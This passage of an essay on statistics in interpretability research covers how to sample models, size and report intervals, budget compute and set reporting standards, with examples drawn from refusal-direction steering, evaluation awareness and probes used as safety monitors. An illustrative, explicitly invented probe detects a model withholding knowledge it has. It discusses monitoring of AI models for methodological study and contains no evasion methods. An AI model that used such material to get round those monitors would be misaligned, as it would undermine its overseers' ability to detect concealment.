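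Family may not be the right way to group models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same company or with the same architecture make more similar errors, but so do pairs of accurate models, even from different companies. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* found no clear family effect. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), the two different models with the most similar errors were a Gemma and a Qwen.

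Some published effective numbers are far below the actual number of models. *Hidden Clones* concludes that 17 models have the statistical power of fewer than three independent voters. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) estimates that five models are equivalent to 1.6 independent evaluations. The second figure is probably too low, because it is calculated from the models' votes rather than their errors, and models also vote alike when they are all correct.

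More importantly, these figures measure whether models fail on the same items, which matters for combining their answers by majority vote. The $\rho$ in the table measures whether models from one family have similar overall results. Two models can miss exactly the same questions and still differ completely in how well a steering method works on them. Seventeen models could therefore be poorly suited to majority voting and still be a decent sample for studying that method.

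### When one model is enough

There are good reasons to study only one or a few models. An existence claim doesn't need a sample, and neither does what Trott calls idiographic research, which describes an individual case. A single counterexample can also refute a universal claim. For example, Manek's results on two Llama models refute the idea that larger models always score higher. These reasons don't apply when the conclusion is about "language models" in general.

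Large effects in well-controlled single cases can also be informative. Psychology has a long tradition of small-N studies, which test a few people thoroughly and treat each person as a separate experiment. Hermann Ebbinghaus published the forgetting curve in 1885 after testing only himself, and later researchers found curves of similar shape in other people. Perception studies still often use a handful of observers, with thousands of trials each.

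Language models suit this approach even better than people do. A researcher can add a direction, remove it, or replace it with a random one, and run the same prompt each time with no fatigue or practice effects. If the refusal rate rises from 2% to 100% only with the real direction, the researcher doesn't need to test 50 more models to conclude that the direction causes refusal in this one.

The small-N tradition works for perception because people's visual systems are very similar, which researchers know from many earlier replications. How similar models are depends on the finding. Armstrong and colleagues added each model's own refusal direction at three depths in the network, and recorded the highest share of harmless prompts the model refused at any of five strengths. Results from four of their models show how much that share can vary.

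| Model | A quarter of the way through | Halfway | Three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 100% | 6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 0% | 100% |

A careful study of Llama-3.1-8B alone would have found a huge effect a quarter of the way through the model and almost none at three quarters. Both results would have been correct for that model but badly wrong for the other three. At a quarter depth, six of the 11 models never refused more than 5% of harmless prompts. A large effect shows that something is happening in the model tested, but it doesn't measure how much models differ. Testing a second and third model, preferably from other families, takes little extra work and can show whether they differ a lot.

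The defence is strongest for a monitor on one deployed model. A company that runs a probe on its own system needs to know whether the probe works there, and an average over 30 other models is hardly relevant. The relevant sample size is then the number of test items. If a probe raises no false alarms on 300 independent harmless conversations, its false-alarm rate on such conversations is below 1% with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 conversations with no false alarms. This is the same calculation as for the 59 models, with conversations in place of models.

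This kind of validation covers only one set of weights and the kinds of conversations tested. It stops applying when the developer fine-tunes or replaces the model, or when users start doing something new. The company then has to validate again, and its results over successive versions gradually become evidence about that line of models.

### Dividing a fixed budget

The variance formula can also show how best to use limited compute. Splitting the variance of Manek's AUROCs gives standard deviations of about 0.037 between families, 0.066 between models within a family, and 0.025 from the 400 prompts. The table applies these values to several designs. The last column keeps the same total variation between models but assumes that half of it lies between families.

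| Families | Models per family | Prompts per model | Standard error of the mean | If half the variation is between families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1,200 | 0.038 | 0.038 |
| 2 | 6 | 400 | 0.033 | 0.041 |
| 4 | 3 | 400 | 0.027 | 0.032 |
| 4 | 3 | 4,000 | 0.027 | 0.031 |
| 12 | 1 | 400 | 0.023 | 0.023 |

Every design uses 4,800 prompt readings except the fourth, which uses ten times as many and is barely more precise. Spreading 12 models over 12 families gives the most precise average under either assumption. The figures are calculated as if each model had its own separate sample of prompts. If all models share one test set, it is worth using a few thousand prompts, which usually take little compute compared with setting up another model.

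Twelve families may be impractical, since each new one can require new code, prompt templates and checks. If adding a family costs $c_f$ and each model costs $c_m$, the best number of models per family is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{c_f}{c_m}\times\frac{\tau_m^2}{\tau_f^2}}$$

The estimates above give about two models per family when the two costs are equal, and three or four when a new family costs four times as much as a model. If half the variation is between families, the numbers drop to one and two. The between-family estimate is too uncertain to support advice more precise than one to four models per family. This advice applies to an average, or to one method's average lead over another.

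A claim about size needs a different design, with several sizes in each family. The range of sizes matters more than the number of models. Models with 1, 4, 16 and 64 billion parameters span twice the range of models with 4, 8, 16 and 32 billion on a log scale. If the scatter around the trend is the same, the wider range halves the standard error of the slope. Achieving that without widening the range would take four times as many models. Two sizes are too few, as Wu and Wei found when they got erratic slopes from pairs of Qwen2.5 models.

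Probe seeds need only a small share of the budget when researchers have plenty of data to build the tool, as with Armstrong and colleagues' refusal direction, but they matter more when data are scarce. When Armstrong and colleagues transferred the correctness direction between models and added only ten ARC questions to the map, average recovery for a single seed ranged from 14% to 65%. Three to five seeds are a reasonable start, with more if their results vary widely.

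Pretraining seeds take far more compute. For a claim about released models in general, that compute is better used to run additional model families. But only pretraining seeds can test whether a mechanism will reappear when a developer retrains the same model, and the small Pythia runs are a good place to start because they require little compute.

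## What papers should report

Readers can do calculations like these only if a paper gives every model's result and explains how the authors chose the models. Several groups have proposed reporting rules that cover some of this. The power law for evaluation awareness is a good test of these rules, because Chaudhary and colleagues dropped a model family after seeing its scores, used the test prompts to choose each model's layer, and gave no intervals.

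### What existing rules cover

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) opens with two peer-reviewed papers that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism in a neural network. A third paper found both partly right, but their methods differed too much for a direct comparison. Lan and colleagues want guidelines that an auditor could check, such as running a method on random models or shuffled labels, reporting cases where it fails, and repeating it with other prompts, datasets and seeds. Reporting failures would have put Qwen's scores beside the others. Lan and colleagues also suggest rerunning experiments with different starting weights, which comes closest to sampling models. But they don't require authors to explain their choice of models, or to calculate an interval that reflects it.

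Two other proposals mostly concern the form of a claim. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) want claims to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. Requiring predictions would have exposed the missing exponent in Chaudhary and colleagues' power law. Lee and colleagues also rate four families of methods and find that none meets all three conditions. They rate probing as reproducible without saying in which models, although this rating is also a general claim about models.

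*Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) ends with a five-point checklist for explainability papers: a clear definition, falsifiable claims, a test of whether the explanation matches the model's behaviour, a real application and an evaluation in its intended setting. None of these points is statistical, and the paper criticises tools for users more than research on model internals. In its survey of 34 researchers and practitioners, 15 said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, which suggests that people want better tests.

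The machine-learning conference NeurIPS rejects papers without review if they lack its checklist. Its guidelines say that claims should match how far the results can be expected to generalize, and that authors should state which source of variation their error bars capture. The paper on medical hallucination probes would satisfy the error-bar rule because it states that its intervals come from resampling questions. The advice on limitations mentions testing on few datasets or with few runs, but doesn't mention testing on few models. Authors may also answer "no" to a checklist question if they justify the answer.

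Much of what is missing appears in *REFORMS*, a 32-item checklist by Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues (2023) for research that uses machine learning to answer scientific questions. Authors must name the population, describe the set they sampled from, argue that it represents the population, and list any samples they excluded and why. The samples are people or records, but if we replace "sample" with "model", these items would have required Chaudhary and colleagues to justify their choice of families and the removal of Qwen. *REFORMS* excludes research on machine-learning methods because such research does not mainly aim to answer questions about a population. That reason doesn't apply to a claim about language models in general, because the claim is about a population of models.

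*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) sets requirements for developers' reports on whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Reports must give the model versions tested, the number of test items and a measure of uncertainty. STREAM also asks developers to state which results would refute their conclusion and whether they registered these in advance. Each report covers one developer's model, so the question of how to sample models doesn't arise. But if a developer tested only an earlier version than the one it released, it must estimate how the two differ in capability to get full credit. A developer that reuses a probe after a model update needs a similar estimate.

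None of the six proposals requires a model-level interval. Only Kapoor and colleagues require authors to justify how they sampled, and they mean data.

### A standard for cross-model claims

McCaslin and colleagues score each item at two levels, "minimum" and "full credit". The table below also has two levels. The first is for exploratory papers, and the second adds requirements for results that someone will use in a safety decision, such as whether to rely on a probe as a monitor.

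| What to report | Exploratory paper | Added for a safety decision | Case that shows the need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | The models the claim is about | The decision it supports, and where the authors expect it to fail | Wu and Wei's law for base models overestimated the error of tuned models in all 56 tests |
| Choice of models | Every model tried, including those left out, with results | A rule for choosing and excluding models, registered before testing | Chaudhary and colleagues dropped Qwen after seeing its scores |
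| Counts | Families, distinct networks, each kind of seed, test items | A calculation showing that the sample is large enough for the claim | Nayan and colleagues' 37 entries are at most 32 networks, from four developers |
| Results | One line per model | A replication by a second team | DoLa changed TruthfulQA accuracy by −0.1 points on average, but by −5 to +6 in individual models |
| Intervals | Item-level, labelled as such | Model-level as well, with families as the units | For the medical probes, the model-level interval was about ten times as wide |
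| A new model | The range observed | A prediction interval, or a forecast recorded in advance | Manek's mean AUROC was 0.73, but a twelfth model could score from 0.55 to 0.91 |
| Layer and settings | What the authors searched, and on which data | Selection on separate data, then one run on unused test items | Gemma 2-27B's 0.586 was the best of 46 layers |
| Comparisons | The number run, including unreported ones | One primary comparison registered in advance, and a correction for the rest | Among 666 pairs of equally good models, about 33 would differ significantly by chance |
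| Null control | One that fits the claim, such as untrained networks for a probe or random directions for steering | Enough repetitions for a p-value, and checks on length, format and vocabulary | Sentiment probes on trained BERT did not significantly beat probes on random networks |
| Baseline | A simple method, tuned as carefully as the new one | The strongest published alternative | A linear probe scored 0.814 with unsuitable settings, while logistic regression scored 0.944 |
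| Code and scores | The score of every test item in every model | Code that someone independent has rerun | The same 3-point lead can have a p-value of 0.01 or 0.25, depending on how the two probes' scores correlate |

The safety column starts with the decision because evidence that is strong enough for one use may be too weak for another. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian government's advice to evaluators, also begins with the purpose of an evaluation and the context it should inform.

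A company that validates a monitor on its own system makes no claim about other models, so it can skip the rows for model-level and prediction intervals, but it should still name the exact version it tested. A circuit paper should add a row for the mean Jaccard index over resampled prompts and the size of the circuit, even if the index is below the proposed threshold of 0.8.

### One result, reported twice

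Here is an invented result, written the way papers often report such findings. It concerns a probe meant to detect when a model withholds an answer it knows.

> Our probe detects withheld knowledge in language models with an AUROC of 0.85 ± 0.01, outperforming linear probes by 0.06 (p < 0.001).

The researchers tested eight models from four families, A to D, but left out family D because its results looked unstable. They used the test prompts to choose the new probe's layer, and trained the baseline linear probe with settings tuned for the new probe. The ± 0.01 comes from five probe seeds. The results below use a layer chosen on separate prompts and a properly tuned baseline.

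| AUROC | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 | C1 | C2 | D1 | D2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New probe | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Tuned logistic regression | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.79 |

A report that met the standard might read:

> We tested the probe in two open models from each of four families. On 2,000 test prompts, its AUROC ranged from 0.68 to 0.88, with a mean of 0.80. The item-level interval for each model is about ± 0.02. The model-level interval for the mean is 0.74 to 0.86, or 0.69 to 0.91 with families as the units. We expect an AUROC between 0.63 and 0.97 on a new model, though it could be as low as 0.54 on one from an untested family. We chose the layer using separate prompts. In our one planned comparison, the probe's mean AUROC was 0.009 higher than that of tuned logistic regression (95% interval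 −0.003 to 0.021). A classifier using only word counts scored 0.66. We published the code and the score for every prompt.

Almost all of the original 0.06 lead has disappeared. Picking the layer on the test prompts accounted for about 0.02 of it, and the badly tuned baseline for almost 0.03. Adding family D back reduced the remaining 0.015 to 0.009. The word-count result also shows that the probe adds almost nothing in D2.

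The new version is much longer, but most of it belongs in the results section. The abstract could report, in about as many words as the original claim, that the probe scored 0.68 to 0.88 in eight models from four families and did not clearly beat tuned logistic regression.

A bigger problem for researchers is that the honest version of a paper is harder to publish. NeurIPS (2026) now lists "Negative Results" as a contribution type with its own reviewing guidelines, and "Concept & Feasibility" as a type for highly novel ideas that a single paper can't fully validate. Reviewers who use these categories can accept an exploratory paper without treating a general claim as established.

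### Cost and the shortage of models

Most of the exploratory column takes little compute. Researchers already know which models they tried and how many comparisons they ran, and they need the score of every item to calculate an AUROC. Tuning the baseline and running a null control take some work, but far less than setting up another model family. The additional families and the second team take the most resources, and these are mostly in the safety column.

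Shared datasets of activations would let researchers test probes on more models with less compute. One group could run a fixed set of prompts through 30 models and publish the activations, so that others could train and test probes without running the models. For a model with 80 layers and 8,192 activations per layer, the last-token activations for 2,000 prompts take up about 2.6 gigabytes at two bytes per number. Storing every token of 200-token prompts would take 200 times as much. Stored activations can't be used to test steering or ablation, which require running the model. Heavy use of one test set also inflates the scores, so the group should keep some labels secret for final tests.

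Few model families have open weights, and fewer still have several pretraining seeds. But the standard doesn't set a minimum number of models, so an exploratory paper on one or two models can meet it by limiting its claim to those models.

Several teams together can test more models than one team can. Many Labs 2 (2018) repeated 28 published psychology findings with a common protocol on 125 samples of people from 36 countries and territories. About half replicated, and effect sizes depended more on the finding than on the sample. Interpretability teams could each run a common protocol on the models they already use, which would show how much results depend on the model. Developers could run it on models whose weights they don't release.

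Lan and colleagues propose an online platform where researchers could post replications, failures and partial results too small for a paper. They haven't yet recruited users, and they acknowledge that researchers currently gain little by checking each other's work.

### Intention and execution

A dishonest author can fill in any checklist. Keita and Homan (2026) argue in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* that a checklist "verifies intention, not execution". Asking for code has also had disappointing results. In a review they cite of nearly 750 machine-learning papers from four security conferences, 40% of the papers came with code or other materials and only 44% of those materials ran, so about 18% of the papers had working code. Committees that check such materials had made no significant difference to how often the materials were available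 or worked.

This is a good reason to prefer reporting items that readers can check. With the score of every test item, a reader can recompute each AUROC, run a paired test and see whether one dataset accounts for the result. Publishing scores won't expose a competent fraud, but the cases in the table involve unreported or questionable choices, not invented numbers. Authors have to publish the scores with the paper, because they rarely keep promises to share data later. Kapoor and colleagues cite a study of 1,792 papers whose authors had said they would share their data on request, and 93% of them did not.

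Keita and Homan's own solution is software that monitors an experiment and produces a signed record that the author can't alter afterwards. The record gives the number of runs, including failed and interrupted ones. That would be useful evidence for the row on comparisons, but it omits anything the researchers ran without the software and can't show whether they chose a sensible set of models.

Preregistration has the opposite limitation. It commits researchers to a plan but, as Keita and Homan point out, doesn't prove that the reported numbers came from carrying it out. Evidence from medicine still suggests that preregistration matters. In 2015, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared large trials of heart-disease treatments funded by a US government institute. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 had found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of 25 published later, when researchers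 had to register that outcome in advance, only two had. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but other things changed over the same period, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

An interpretability team could register its list of models and its rule for excluding any of them in an afternoon.

### Statistics as ritual

The machine-learning researcher Ben Recht objects to the rules themselves. In *standard error of what now*, Recht (2025) notes that the NeurIPS checklist had one line about error bars in 2021. By 2024 it had a long paragraph about how to calculate and describe them, while releasing code remained optional. Recht considers such rules arbitrary and says nobody has explained why, or whether, they improve papers. If a test has only 15 questions, Recht would rather look at the answers than calculate a standard error.

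The evidence for checklists is thin. According to Kapoor and colleagues, about half of the papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2018 included code and data. After the conference introduced a checklist in 2019 that recommended including them, the share rose to over 75%. There was no comparison group, so sharing might have increased anyway. Even if the checklist caused the whole rise, more sharing doesn't show that the papers' conclusions became more reliable.

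Recht is also right that a small sample is best read result by result. With four or eight models, each model's result is the main evidence, and the interval is a rough summary that depends on assumptions nobody can check with so few families. A paper could report a correct item-level interval, satisfy the NeurIPS rule and still generalize from one language model to all of them. Lan and colleagues also warn that passing a checklist can give a "false sense of rigor".

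But looking at the answers is enough only when the claim is about those answers, as in Recht's example of a machine that solves a hard problem. Looking at the answers doesn't show how well a probe will work on a new model.

A journal or conference that wants only a few rules should therefore start by requiring the results for every model (including excluded models), the data used for each choice, and the score of every item. Readers can calculate most of the intervals and corrections from these. In *metascience of pull requests* (2025), Recht argues for a single mandate: stronger norms of openness about code, data and models. That would provide most of this information, but it would have to cover abandoned runs as well as published ones. Otherwise, authors could release everything behind their published results without revealing that they had left out a model family.
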